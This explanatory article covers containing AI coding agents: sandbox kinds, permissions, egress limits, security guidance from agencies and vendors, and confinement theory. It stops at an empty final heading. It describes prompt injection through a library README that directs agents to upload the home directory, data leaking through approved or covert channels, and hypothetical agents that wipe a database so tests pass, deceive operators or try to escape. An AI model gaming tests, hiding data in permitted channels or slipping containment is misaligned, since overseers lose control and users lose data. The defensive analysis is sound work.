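# Why agent containment is treated as a layer of defence and not a guarantee

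## What agent containment is and what a guarantee would require

Agent containment limits what an AI agent can reach or do, using controls in its environment that apply whatever the agent's model decides. An AI agent is a language model in a software loop that lets it take actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files and calling web services, often for long stretches with nobody watching. Confining untrusted programs is an old problem in computer security, and *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes agent containment as classic confinement applied to something that may follow instructions from any text it reads. The companies that sell agents, including Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex), build containment into their products and publish guidance on setting it up.

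### An agent at work

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". For example, suppose a developer at a company with a web shop asks a coding agent to upgrade an outdated library and get the tests passing again. The agent works in a project folder that holds the shop's code. Because some tests run against a database at a hosting provider, it has a cloud credential, a secret key that gives access to the company's account there. It can also reach a package registry, the public server from which build tools download libraries.

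The agent program starts by assembling a list of messages that contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the developer's request. It sends the list to the model, which returns text. If the text contains a request for a tool, such as one to run the tests, the program extracts the command, runs it and appends the output to the list. It then calls the model again with the longer list. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches its step limit. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approving the actions of coding agents, starts from a minimal version of this loop, in which the model proposes one shell command per step and reads the result.

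The model acts on files only through the program around it, which has whatever access the operator has given it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that code an agent writes can use the files, credentials and network of the environment it runs in. On a developer's laptop, that usually means far more access than a library upgrade needs.

The loop also puts the developer's request in the same list as the output of every command and the text of every file the agent has opened, including the README of the new library, which a stranger wrote. If the README tells AI assistants to upload the contents of the home directory, the model may treat that as part of the job. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents (general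 assistants that run on the user's own machine, not coding agents) and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted text in this way.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated place to run code, but people use the term loosely. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026), a security engineer's survey of the field, also counts network limits, credentials and monitoring as layers of the sandbox. The narrower definition treats those controls as separate, which helps when one of them fails and the others do not.

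The kinds of sandbox differ mostly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to open a file or a network connection.

A restricted process runs on the developer's machine like any other program, but under a profile that specifies which operations the kernel refuses. macOS has a built-in facility for this called Seatbelt; on Linux the usual tool is bubblewrap. Every program the process starts inherits the restriction, so the kernel can see and control what those programs do too. This is the main reason for enforcing limits at this level. A coding agent runs arbitrary code by design, and a check inside the agent program can inspect only the command it is about to launch. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that once that command is running and starts other programs, the agent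 program can neither see nor control what they do.

A container gives the code its own view of the file system, the running programs and the network, so the developer's other files can be left out. It still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let code escape, just as it could from a restricted process. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, so a flaw in that inner kernel does not directly expose the host. gVisor is an intermediate option that intercepts a container's requests and handles most of them before they reach the host's kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the options as follows.

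| Kind of sandbox | Kernel | Strength of isolation | Cost in speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted process | The host's | Good, with secure defaults | Very low |
| Container | The host's | Depends on the setup | Low |
| Container with gVisor | The host's, behind an intercepting layer | Excellent, if set up correctly | Medium to high; some file-heavy work runs 10 to 200 times slower |
| Virtual machine | Its own | Excellent, if set up correctly | High |

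The ratings are the vendor's judgement, not measurements. Anthropic adds that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor, because its strength depends on the software that simulates the hardware.

Containment also depends on how much of the agent runs inside the boundary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in sandbox that covers only the shell commands it runs. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the agent's file-editing tools and connectors to other services run outside that sandbox, and an operator who wants to contain them has to run the whole program in a sandbox, container or virtual machine.

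A sandbox of any of these kinds can stop the web-shop agent's commands from altering the developer's other projects or the system's start-up files, but it may not stop them from reading those files. Under the defaults that Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gave in May 2026, sandboxed commands could write only to the working folder but could read nearly the whole computer. If the cloud credential is in a file in the home directory, the agent can open it until someone adds a rule against that. NVIDIA similarly lists a block on writes outside the workspace as mandatory and a block on reads as recommended.

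### Permissions and egress limits

Permissions are rules on which files, tools, accounts and operations an agent may use. A permission rule determines whether an action runs at all, while a sandbox limits what the action can access once it is running. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the same split for Codex, with a "sandbox mode" for what the agent can technically do and an "approval policy" for when it must stop and ask. In the example, the developer might let the agent run tests freely, require confirmation before it publishes code to the shared repository, and forbid changes to the agent's own settings.

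Some of the most useful permissions are set outside the agent. The hosting provider has its own access rules, and the company can issue a credential that only allows reading one test database. These measures limit the agent's authority, meaning what it may do with access it legitimately holds. An operator can also keep the credential away from the agent by having a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox, attach the key to outgoing requests. Anthropic recommends this because the agent cannot leak a key it doesn't have. But unless the proxy also checks requests, it will attach the key to harmful ones too, so if the key allows deleting the shop's customer records, the agent can delete them.

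Egress limits are rules on which outside destinations the agent's traffic may reach. They often use an allowlist, a list of approved destinations, and a proxy that refuses all others. Defaults differ between products. *Shall We Approve?* notes that Codex switches the network off by default, while Claude Code's sandbox allows only approved domains. *Running Codex safely* says that OpenAI, in its own use of Codex, allows expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In the example, an egress limit stops the agent from sending the shop's code to an attacker's server. It also stops a malicious program in the sandbox from opening a connection that would let someone control the machine remotely.

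But the upgrade cannot happen unless the agent can reach the registry. The registry is therefore a permitted channel, which is a connection or tool that the operator leaves open because the agent needs it. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any destination on its allowlist. A list of destinations does not by itself distinguish downloads from uploads. Sometimes an operator can close the channel early. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex installs the libraries in a setup phase with network access. By default, OpenAI then takes the agent offline and removes the stored secrets before the agent begins work. This works for a task whose libraries are known in advance, but less well for the web-shop agent, which may discover halfway through that it needs another library.

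Anthropic considers a sandbox effective only if it limits both file and network access. An agent under an attacker's influence could send out every secret it can read if the network were open, and it could alter system files to regain network access if only the network were restricted.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks of agents by origin. In user misuse, the person instructing the agent tells it to do something harmful, from malice or carelessness. For example, the developer might tell it to switch off a security check that keeps failing, or to run a destructive command that the developer doesn't understand. Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody asked for. The web-shop agent might wipe the database because an empty one makes the tests pass. Anthropic does not expect this category simply to shrink as models improve, because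 more capable models make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. External attackers reach the agent through its tools, files or network connections, using prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

A read-only credential protects the database without anyone having to work out whether the deletion request began with a developer's carelessness, a model's error or malicious instructions in a README.

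Model-layer defences work on the agent's behaviour. They include training, standing instructions, and classifiers (smaller models that screen what the agent reads or is about to do), and they make harmful actions less likely without making them impossible. Anthropic reports that when Claude Opus 4.7 was tested on a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks run by the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who could make 100 attempts and adapt them succeeded in roughly 5 to 6% of cases. Repeated attempts don't help against a working file rule, because it blocks every forbidden write. But if a software flaw or wrong configuration breaks the rule, it may fail every time, for anyone who finds the gap.

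Each kind of defence can also prevent some harms that the other cannot. The agent is supposed to edit the shop's code, so a file rule that allows sound edits also allows one that quietly weakens the login page. Training might prevent the bad edit, and a human reviewer might catch it. Approval prompts combine the two kinds of defence, because software enforces the pause but what happens next depends on the judgement of a person or, in newer products, of another model.

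### What would count as a guarantee

In security engineering, a guarantee means that a specified property holds against a specified adversary under stated assumptions. A claim that omits any of the three is too vague to test.

"The agent cannot write outside its folder" can be a claim of this kind. The property is that no command the agent starts will change a file outside the project folder. The adversary can be the worst case, a model that an attacker controls completely, along with any code it writes or downloads. The assumptions are that the kernel enforces its rules correctly, that the sandbox is running with the intended settings, that every tool able to write is inside it, and that nobody grants an exception. If the agent changed even one file outside the folder while these assumptions held, the claim would be false.

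Claude Code's built-in sandbox comes close to this, and its documentation shows how much the claim depends on its assumptions. The operating system enforces the write limit, which also covers child processes such as npm, the program that installs JavaScript libraries. However, as Anthropic described the product in May 2026, the limit covered only shell commands, and permission rules governed the file-editing tools. A user could approve running a particular command outside the sandbox. If the sandbox failed to start, Claude Code by default showed a warning and continued without it, though an administrator could make it stop instead. The claim can still be true, but it depends on facts about a particular machine, which somebody has to check.

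Commey gives a fuller example, for a research prototype in which a coding agent can affect files, programs and the network only by sending requests to a separate program, the broker. Commey assumes that the adversary controls the model and all code in the sandbox, may have planted files in the project beforehand, and knows the policy. The trusted parts are the kernel and its sandbox, the broker, the operator who writes the policy and the person who reviews approvals. Commey names five properties. Every effect passes through the broker. The broker bases its decision on the actual file or program a request will use, not just its name, provided that nothing outside the system changes the project folder in the meantime. Programs started by a permitted request obey the same file rules or stricter ones. An approval allows one execution of exactly what the reviewer saw. Every well-formed request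 leaves a signed record.

The exclusions are as much a part of the guarantee as the properties. The guarantee does not cover flaws in the kernel or the sandbox, data that the agent is allowed to read and sends out in traffic to an approved destination, or a reviewer who approves something harmful because its description was persuasive. A guarantee that holds against an adversary with full control of the model also covers the model's own misbehaviour, since a model that errs by itself can do nothing that an adversary controlling it could not. It does not cover misuse by users, because the operator and the reviewer are among the trusted parts.

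"The agent is safe" cannot be put into this form because it leaves the property, the adversary and the assumptions unspecified. "Safe" might mean that the agent leaks nothing, deletes nothing or writes no bad code, and each of these calls for different controls. Listing every harmful outcome would not solve the problem, because whether an outcome is harmful often depends on facts that no boundary can observe. For example, deleting the test database could be a disastrous mistake or the assigned task, and the request to the hosting provider would look the same in both cases. Computer scientists have worked out formal conditions for what a boundary can enforce, and "harmful" in this open sense does not meet them.

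### Blast radius, defence in depth and residual risk

Anthropic divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It calls the second part the blast radius, meaning the most damage an agent could do if everything meant to steer it failed. For the web-shop agent, the blast radius is the loss or corruption of everything in the project folder, whatever the cloud credential permits, and the disclosure of anything the agent can both read and send out. Replacing an administrator's key with a read-only one greatly shrinks the blast radius but doesn't change how likely the model is to err.

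Defence in depth is the use of several different safeguards, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. NIST's *defense-in-depth*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes "variable barriers across multiple layers" and includes people and procedures as well as technology. Writers on agents use the term in a sense closer to Oman's official definition, which describes layers that guard against the failure of a single component (Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, the German research organisation's collection of national definitions). The safeguards have to be different for this to work. Two containers on the same machine share a kernel, so a single flaw in it could defeat both, whereas a file rule and a read-only credential share little that could fail.

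The plainest of NIST's several definitions of *residual risk* is the portion of risk left once security measures are in place. Someone then has to accept that risk, reduce it further or refuse it. With the file rule, the egress limit and the read-only key all working, the web-shop agent can still write bad code into the project and pass data to the registry. The company could lower the first risk by having a person review each change, and the second by hosting a copy of the registry that accepts no uploads.

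## What published security guidance says containment can do

Government agencies, industry groups and vendors have published much advice on securing AI agents since late 2025. They broadly agree that operators should restrict what agents can do and that some risk remains afterwards. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, made this point about sandboxes most plainly in a summer 2026 post, which warned that "executing an agent inside a sandbox is not a guarantee for success" (CoSAI, 2026).

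Other issuers are less direct. The most detailed government document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend isolation but never say that it is insufficient. Readers have to infer that from the general advice to "avoid reliance on a single security mechanism" and from the many other measures the agencies recommend.

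### What isolation is for

The six agencies sort the security risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from agents that hold more access than they need, and from attackers who steal an agent's credentials and pose as it.
- Design and configuration risks come from choices that developers and operators make in advance, such as checking an agent's permissions once at start-up and never again.
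- Behaviour risks cover agents that misread a request, take a harmful shortcut, deceive their operators or follow an attacker's instructions.
- Structural risks come from the links between agents, tools and outside services, through which one fault can spread.
- Accountability risks arise because long chains of automated decisions make it hard to trace what caused an action.

Isolation mainly limits how far a fault can spread. The agencies write that it "can reduce cascading issues should the agent behave unexpectedly or maliciously". Under that heading, they recommend only that operators use isolation and segmentation to limit the blast radius, put high-risk agents in separate domains, and deny agents write access to logs. Elsewhere they recommend sandboxes, without specifying a kind, for testing agents before release and for restricting newly deployed agents, whose access the operator then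 widens in stages.

Two of the agencies' invented scenarios show why they spend more space on access than on isolation. In one, a company gives an agent that installs security patches broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. In the other, a procurement agent has access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Neither attack depends on a sandbox failing. The rule against write access to logs would have protected the firewall logs, but a sandbox would not have stopped the payments, because approving them was the procurement agent's job.

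The agencies mainly recommend least privilege, the old security principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. They say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, a fresh check of the agent's rights at every request, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. The web-shop agent's key to the test database, for example, would expire after the upgrade.

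CoSAI distinguishes more sharply between what an agent can reach and what it is authorised to do. In its example, an agent used legitimate access to cancel a stranger's gym booking. The access rules specified which service the agent could call but not whose bookings it could change. CoSAI therefore wants rules that also specify whose resources an agent may act on and up to what limit. If an agent hands work to a second agent, the second should get the same authority or less.

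The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also supports limits on authority, but its reasoning starts from the weakness of the model itself. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, one of its technical directors, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the website runs it. Developers can stop the older attack by passing the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that nobody can do the same for a language model, because it only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have such a fix.

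David C argues that designers should therefore concentrate on deterministic safeguards outside the model and assume that a successful attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. He endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule is easy to apply to an assistant that sorts email from strangers. But if it were applied strictly to the web-shop agent, the agent would lose the cloud credential as soon as it opened the new library's README, and the tests could not run. A developer would have to split the work between an agent that reads outside text and one that holds the credential, or accept an exception.

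When David C calls prompt injection a "residual risk", he means that training, filters and careful prompts will not remove it. This supports using controls outside the model. He does not discuss sandboxes, and his argument is weaker support for the claim that outside controls are also insufficient, although he expects some risk to remain after all the measures he recommends.

### How strong the boundary has to be

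CoSAI gives three reasons why a sandbox is no guarantee. The sandbox may contain exploitable flaws, be misconfigured, or lack controls fine enough to restrict what the agent does. Better engineering can reduce the flaws and configuration errors. But a flawless sandbox would still permit the gym cancellation, so addressing the lack of fine controls requires something other than stronger isolation.

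The documents differ on how much strength to require. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, lists three controls as mandatory. Operators must block network traffic except to known destinations, block writes outside the workspace, and block all writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever those files are. The configuration files matter because they can start programs that often run outside the sandbox. The team then recommends six further controls:

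- Block reads outside the workspace.
- Put the whole development environment in the sandbox, including everything it starts.
- Give the sandbox its own kernel, for example with a virtual machine.
- Ask for approval every time an action would break an isolation rule.
- Keep secrets away from the agent and supply them only when needed.
- Clear out sandboxes so that code and secrets don't pile up in them.

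NVIDIA thus treats a separate kernel as desirable but optional. It claims only that its mandatory controls together "block simple exploitation techniques observed in practice". Its advice does not cover harm from inaccurate or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. It therefore would not cover the web-shop agent weakening the login page while staying in its folder.

CoSAI has a longer list. For developers who run agents on their own machines, it accepts the operating system's built-in sandboxing as "the practical baseline" and reserves gVisor and small virtual machines for work that needs stronger isolation. It is otherwise stricter than NVIDIA. It says strong sandboxing requires keeping credentials away from the agent, which NVIDIA only recommends. It also wants operators to treat every permitted channel, including the agent's connection to its own model, as a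 way for data to leave, and to run automatic checks before the agent starts to confirm that the file and network limits work. CoSAI thinks nobody can promise flawless software, so it asks that the isolation software have no known exploitable flaws and that the time taken to fix new ones be measured.

Some of this difference comes from the adversary each issuer has in mind. NVIDIA is mainly concerned with an outsider who plants instructions in material the agent reads. CoSAI treats the agent as an insider because of its access and skill, not its intentions, and says that "the sandbox must hold against a model that wants to escape". This is compatible with its warning that sandboxes are no guarantee, because a designer can aim for a boundary that holds in the worst case and still plan for its failure.

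Vendors also disagree about how strong isolation should be. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued specifically for isolation based on virtual machines, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a survey of comments that companies and others sent to the US government in 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for isolation "where possible" without specifying how strong it should be.

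### When a person must approve

The advice diverges most on human approval. The six agencies treat it as essential for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They say the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They suggest that several agents agree before taking an action with moderate stakes, and they want human approval as well when the stakes are high.

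NVIDIA is warier of relying on user approval. It warns of habituation, in which users who see many requests begin to approve them without reading. It recommends letting the agent work freely within its workspace, refusing the most dangerous actions outright, and keeping approval as a rarely used fallback for everything else. Each approval should cover a single action. NVIDIA rules out approval for changes to the agent's configuration, which users should make by hand.

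CoSAI's list of eleven requirements for strong sandboxing does not include human approval. The closest requirement is a circuit breaker that automatically suspends an agent when its access pattern looks abnormal. David C does not include approval among his main steps either, but OpenAI builds human approval into Codex.

These positions are closer than they look, because the agencies and NVIDIA both want a person to review unfamiliar network connections, and the agencies acknowledge that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. NVIDIA is writing for developers who may see dozens of requests in an afternoon, while the agencies are writing for organisations that run critical infrastructure, where one wrong deletion could cause serious harm. Still, an operator who followed the agencies' advice without NVIDIA's warning could end up with a safeguard that provides little protection in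 practice.

### What the issuers add to containment

Nearly all the issuers want monitoring. David C expects attackers will usually need several attempts, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. CoSAI says the sandbox should raise an alarm when it blocks something. Without an alarm, the operator learns nothing about the attempt. CoSAI also wants alerts and logs kept where the agent cannot alter them, and the six agencies want the same for logs.

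The guidance documents also differ on what to do if the remaining risk is too high. The agencies recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent or could be dropped. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. David C writes that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs". CoSAI and NVIDIA focus on how to run agents more safely.

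Two other bodies often cited on agent security say less about containment. OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its Top 10 for agents in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list's central principle as "least agency", or giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. The article also describes a chain of failures in which an attacker changes the agent's goal, the agent misuses its tools, the damage spreads, and people trust the results too much. The OWASP GenAI Security Project had already included "Excessive Agency" in its 2025 list for language-model applications.

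NIST has so far mostly asked questions. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited comments on how operators could constrain an agent's environment and undo unwanted actions, and on how mature the available controls are. It imposed no requirements. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. In October 2026, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems among its "proposed use cases", and the only draft it offered was an outline for predictive AI.

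The table compares the documents. OpenAI's row draws on its product documentation, and OWASP's on TechRepublic's account.

| Issuer and date | Controls | What containment leaves open | What the issuer adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian Signals Directorate and five partners, May 2026 | Least privilege, isolation, approval for high-impact actions | No statement that isolation is insufficient; its purpose is to "limit blast radius" | Monitoring, rollback, separate identities for agents, low-risk tasks only |
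| David C, UK NCSC, December 2025 | Deterministic limits on tools and privileges | No discussion of sandboxes; prompt injection stays a "residual risk" | Logging, marking of untrusted text, training for developers |
| CoSAI, summer 2026 | Sandboxing by the operating system, egress limits, credentials out of the agent's reach, checks on every action | Flaws, wrong settings and excess authority; a sandbox "is not a guarantee" | Alarms, tamper-evident logs, tests before each run |
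| NVIDIA AI Red Team | Egress limits, no writes outside the workspace or to configuration files | More than "simple exploitation techniques"; harmful output is out of scope | Six recommended controls, including a separate kernel |
| OWASP, December 2025 | "Least agency", least privilege, input validation | Failures that spread from a hijacked goal | Human oversight, threat modelling |
| NIST request, January 2026 | None required | No position; asks about "the maturity of these methods" | Questions on monitoring, approval and rollback |
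| NIST overlays, October 2026 | None yet for agents | No position; agents are among the "proposed use cases" | A general catalogue of security controls to build on |
| OpenAI, Codex documentation | A "sandbox mode" that limits files and network | Code can use whatever its environment contains, including credentials | An "approval policy" |

### How independent the sources are

The seven issuers point in a similar direction, but this is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately. The UK's NCSC, one of the six agencies, employs David C. The six agencies refer readers to OWASP's lists, NIST's publications and a European standard on AI security. David C also cites OWASP, and he aligns his advice with a related standard from the same European body. He draws on vendor research too. He credits researchers at Google and ETH Zurich with early work on designs that limit prompt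 injection, and Microsoft with showing that marking untrusted text makes attacks harder.

OWASP's list is partly the work of vendors. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) credits more than 100 contributors, including security researchers, user organisations and "leading cybersecurity and Gen AI technology providers". Vendors also use the list in their marketing. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* goes through OWASP's risks and explains how its own product, Prisma AIRS, protects against them.

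The same companies also responded to NIST's request for information. Palo Alto Networks was among the firms that, in the Technology Policy Institute's survey, recommended the most popular combination of controls: least privilege, isolation and oversight while the agent runs. Companies that sell agents responded too, including Anthropic (2026) and the search company Perplexity, whose reply Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted for publication as *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. Some of the advice matched the adviser's business. Okta, which sells identity management, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities", and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on domain names. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) is NIST's own overview of the replies. If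 NIST's eventual guidance agrees with what vendors already recommend, that will be partly because vendors helped inform it.

CoSAI is a partial exception because its post cites neither OWASP nor the six agencies, and relies mainly on incident disclosures, security research and its own earlier papers. Its agreement with the agencies therefore does not come from copying them. But CoSAI does have commercial interests. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA were among its founding sponsors in 2024, and it recommends NVIDIA's OpenShell, among other tools, for developers' machines.

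These interests differ. A company that sells monitoring or identity management benefits when customers believe that a sandbox is not enough. A company that sells agents wants customers to feel safe using them, but it also has reason to warn that security depends partly on the customer, since the warning may limit its blame when something goes wrong. The six agencies sell neither agents nor security products, but they may lean towards caution because the public will blame them for a breach in critical infrastructure and is unlikely to notice if useful agents go undeployed. These incentives don't make the advice wrong, but they do make the number of signatures weak evidence that it is well founded.

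The documents also draw on the same older principles. Least privilege and defence in depth were standard in computer security long before language models, and the six agencies explicitly ask organisations to apply them to agents. CISA (2026), which announced the guidance, also lists "layered defense strategies" among its recommendations. Much of the agreement therefore reflects common professional training. It still carries some weight because the principles have a long record with other software, but it is not the same as several groups testing agents separately and getting the same result.

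### Judgement without failure rates

The guidance records what experienced people believe, and most of its evidence cannot show how often controls fail. The agencies illustrate their advice with invented scenarios, and NVIDIA relies on its red team's experience. CoSAI cites real incidents, which prove that a kind of failure is possible but give no failure rate without a count of the comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. According to the Technology Policy Institute, two research organisations told NIST that attackers who adapt their methods get past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time, but that figure is for defences against manipulation of the model, not for sandboxes.

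An operator can still use the guidance to decide which controls to install and which kinds of failure to plan for. It helps much less with choosing between a container and a virtual machine, or with estimating how much risk a second safeguard removes, because both depend on measurements. The six agencies acknowledge that existing methods for evaluating agents only partly capture real conditions, and that the resulting gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

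## Arguments from security theory

Security theory can show what a containment boundary can guarantee, but it cannot supply the missing failure rates. Three of the arguments that bear on agents are decades old and concern ordinary programs. The most recent is a 2021 proof about computation in general, and it supports a weaker conclusion than its title suggests.

### Leaks through channels a program needs

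In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Operating systems could already stop such a program from opening files the customer had not given it access to. Lampson asked how to stop it from passing on the data the customer had given it to do its job. He noted that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas wrong output at least gives the customer evidence for a complaint.

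Lampson listed ways a program could leak data to its owner. The program could write the data to a file its owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how heavily it uses the processor and disk, so that another program on the same machine could read a signal from changes in the system's speed. He sorted these into storage channels (such as files), legitimate channels (such as the bill) and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information.

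Lampson argued that a program that calls no other program cannot leak, but that this rule is "quite impractical" because it forbids even an ordinary request to read a file, which can carry a signal. In practice the program has to call others, and each of those must be either confined or trusted. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and it deserves that trust only if its designers have found and blocked every channel it offers. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

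Lampson proposed masking the legitimate and covert channels that designers know about. The customer decides everything the program puts into a channel, and the operating system enforces the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity. Since enforcement may take a lot of computing resources, a customer could instead accept some leakage and limit its rate.

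For the web-shop agent, the package registry is a legitimate channel. The agent has to request libraries, and which ones it requests and when can carry information out even if every destination is approved. Masking would require the developer to fix the requests in advance, much as OpenAI's setup phase for Codex does, but the web-shop agent may have to choose some libraries as it works. Leaks through legitimate channels also happen in practice, and Anthropic has reported a case in which data left through an approved domain.

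A slow leak matters more when the secret is small. At an illustrative rate of one bit per second, a covert channel would leak a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes but take about 250 years to leak a one-gigabyte customer database. Capping the channel at that rate would protect the database but do almost nothing for the key, which is a good reason to keep keys out of the sandbox.

The argument concerns only secrecy, so a perfectly confined agent could still delete everything in its folder. Covert channels also need a program that deliberately encodes data and someone watching for the signal. An agent that has merely misread its task will not encode data this way, although an attacker's code running in the sandbox might. Lampson also argued that confinement is feasible for an operator who accepts a slower and less convenient system.

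### Checking every action

A year earlier, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, had set out three requirements for trusting the part of a system that decides whether a program may use a resource. This part, now usually called a reference monitor, must check every access, be impossible for programs to tamper with, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

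Each requirement supports the others. The policy does not hold on any route that avoids the check. If a program can alter the check, the policy holds only until the program does so. Unless someone can examine the whole mechanism, nobody can know whether it meets the other two requirements.

By this standard, an instruction in a prompt is not a boundary. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that rules written in a prompt meet none of the three requirements. The model can disregard them, later text can override them, and nobody can establish by inspection how a model will respond to every possible input.

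Li and colleagues also compared agents with operating systems, whose protections have been developed over about fifty years. They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for each one's counterpart in agents. Only 11 carried over intact. Another 65 were missing, and most of those were protections, such as separate privilege levels and records of a program's actions that the program cannot change.

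Thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI then covered 25 mechanisms for which the documentation did not settle whether code or prompt text enforced the limit. The tests matched the earlier analysis for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for 7 and changed the verdict for 2. The products fell short of Anderson's first requirement because access checks sat in individual tools, so a rule on one tool did not bind the others. They also fell short on resistance to tampering, because all three accepted a forged record of an earlier session as genuine, and a permission check that relied on a model received text that the agent controlled.

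Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in the four general-purpose agents they examined. In all four, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over one may be able to reach the other. If an agent program enforces its own rules, somebody also has to verify the whole program, which is difficult because these programs are large and change quickly. OpenClaw, the best known of the four, had accumulated more than 100 published vulnerabilities within months of its release in November 2025, 46 of them rated high or critical.

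The count of 65 missing mechanisms is not a measure of risk, since some matter much more than others and the verdicts are the researchers' own. The researchers left out sandboxes around the whole agent because they were studying protection inside it. Such a sandbox comes much closer to Anderson's standard, because the kernel checks every file that any process opens and an ordinary process has no permitted way to change the kernel. It falls short mainly because of the kernel's size. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody has verified all of it. Commey's broker moves the decisions into a smaller program, but it still depends on the kernel.

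Even a perfect monitor would only apply the policy its operator had written.

### Misused authority

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy recalled the best-known case of a policy working as written and still producing the wrong result. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had given a compiler permission to write to a system folder, where the compiler kept usage statistics. The same folder held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that folder, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

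Every access check worked correctly. The compiler had authority from both the user and the operator, but it could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. Users pass the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name. A user who has no right to the billing file has no token for it, and so cannot direct the compiler to write to it.

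Prompt injection puts an agent in the compiler's position. The stranger who wrote the new library's README has no right to read the developer's home directory, but the agent has that right. If the agent obeys the README, the operating system allows the access because a permitted program is reading a permitted file. The agent's problem is harder to fix than the compiler's, which was confused only about the name of a file and needed only a different way of passing names. A language model can be confused about whole instructions, because it cannot reliably tell who wrote them. David C's rule applies Hardy's remedy from outside the model by requiring the model's privileges to drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

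*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker use this kind of confusion to steal data. The agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails because the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to reach the model, or no way to get the data out. The web-shop agent meets all three conditions, since it holds the shop's code and a cloud credential, reads strangers' files, and can reach the registry.

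Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this weakness, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack. He notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. This is some evidence that egress limits work once somebody knows which route to close. Such fixes help less when users connect tools from different suppliers, because the combination may exist only on the user's machine, where no single vendor is responsible for it.

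Willison's test covers theft but not damage. An agent with no network access could still follow a malicious README and wipe the project. An agent's authority can also cause harm without an attacker, as in CoSAI's example of an agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking. Hardy's argument establishes that correct access rules and intact isolation do not guarantee a correct outcome, but it doesn't cover how often things go wrong, which depends on the model and on how much authority the operator has granted.

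### Why no procedure can detect all harm

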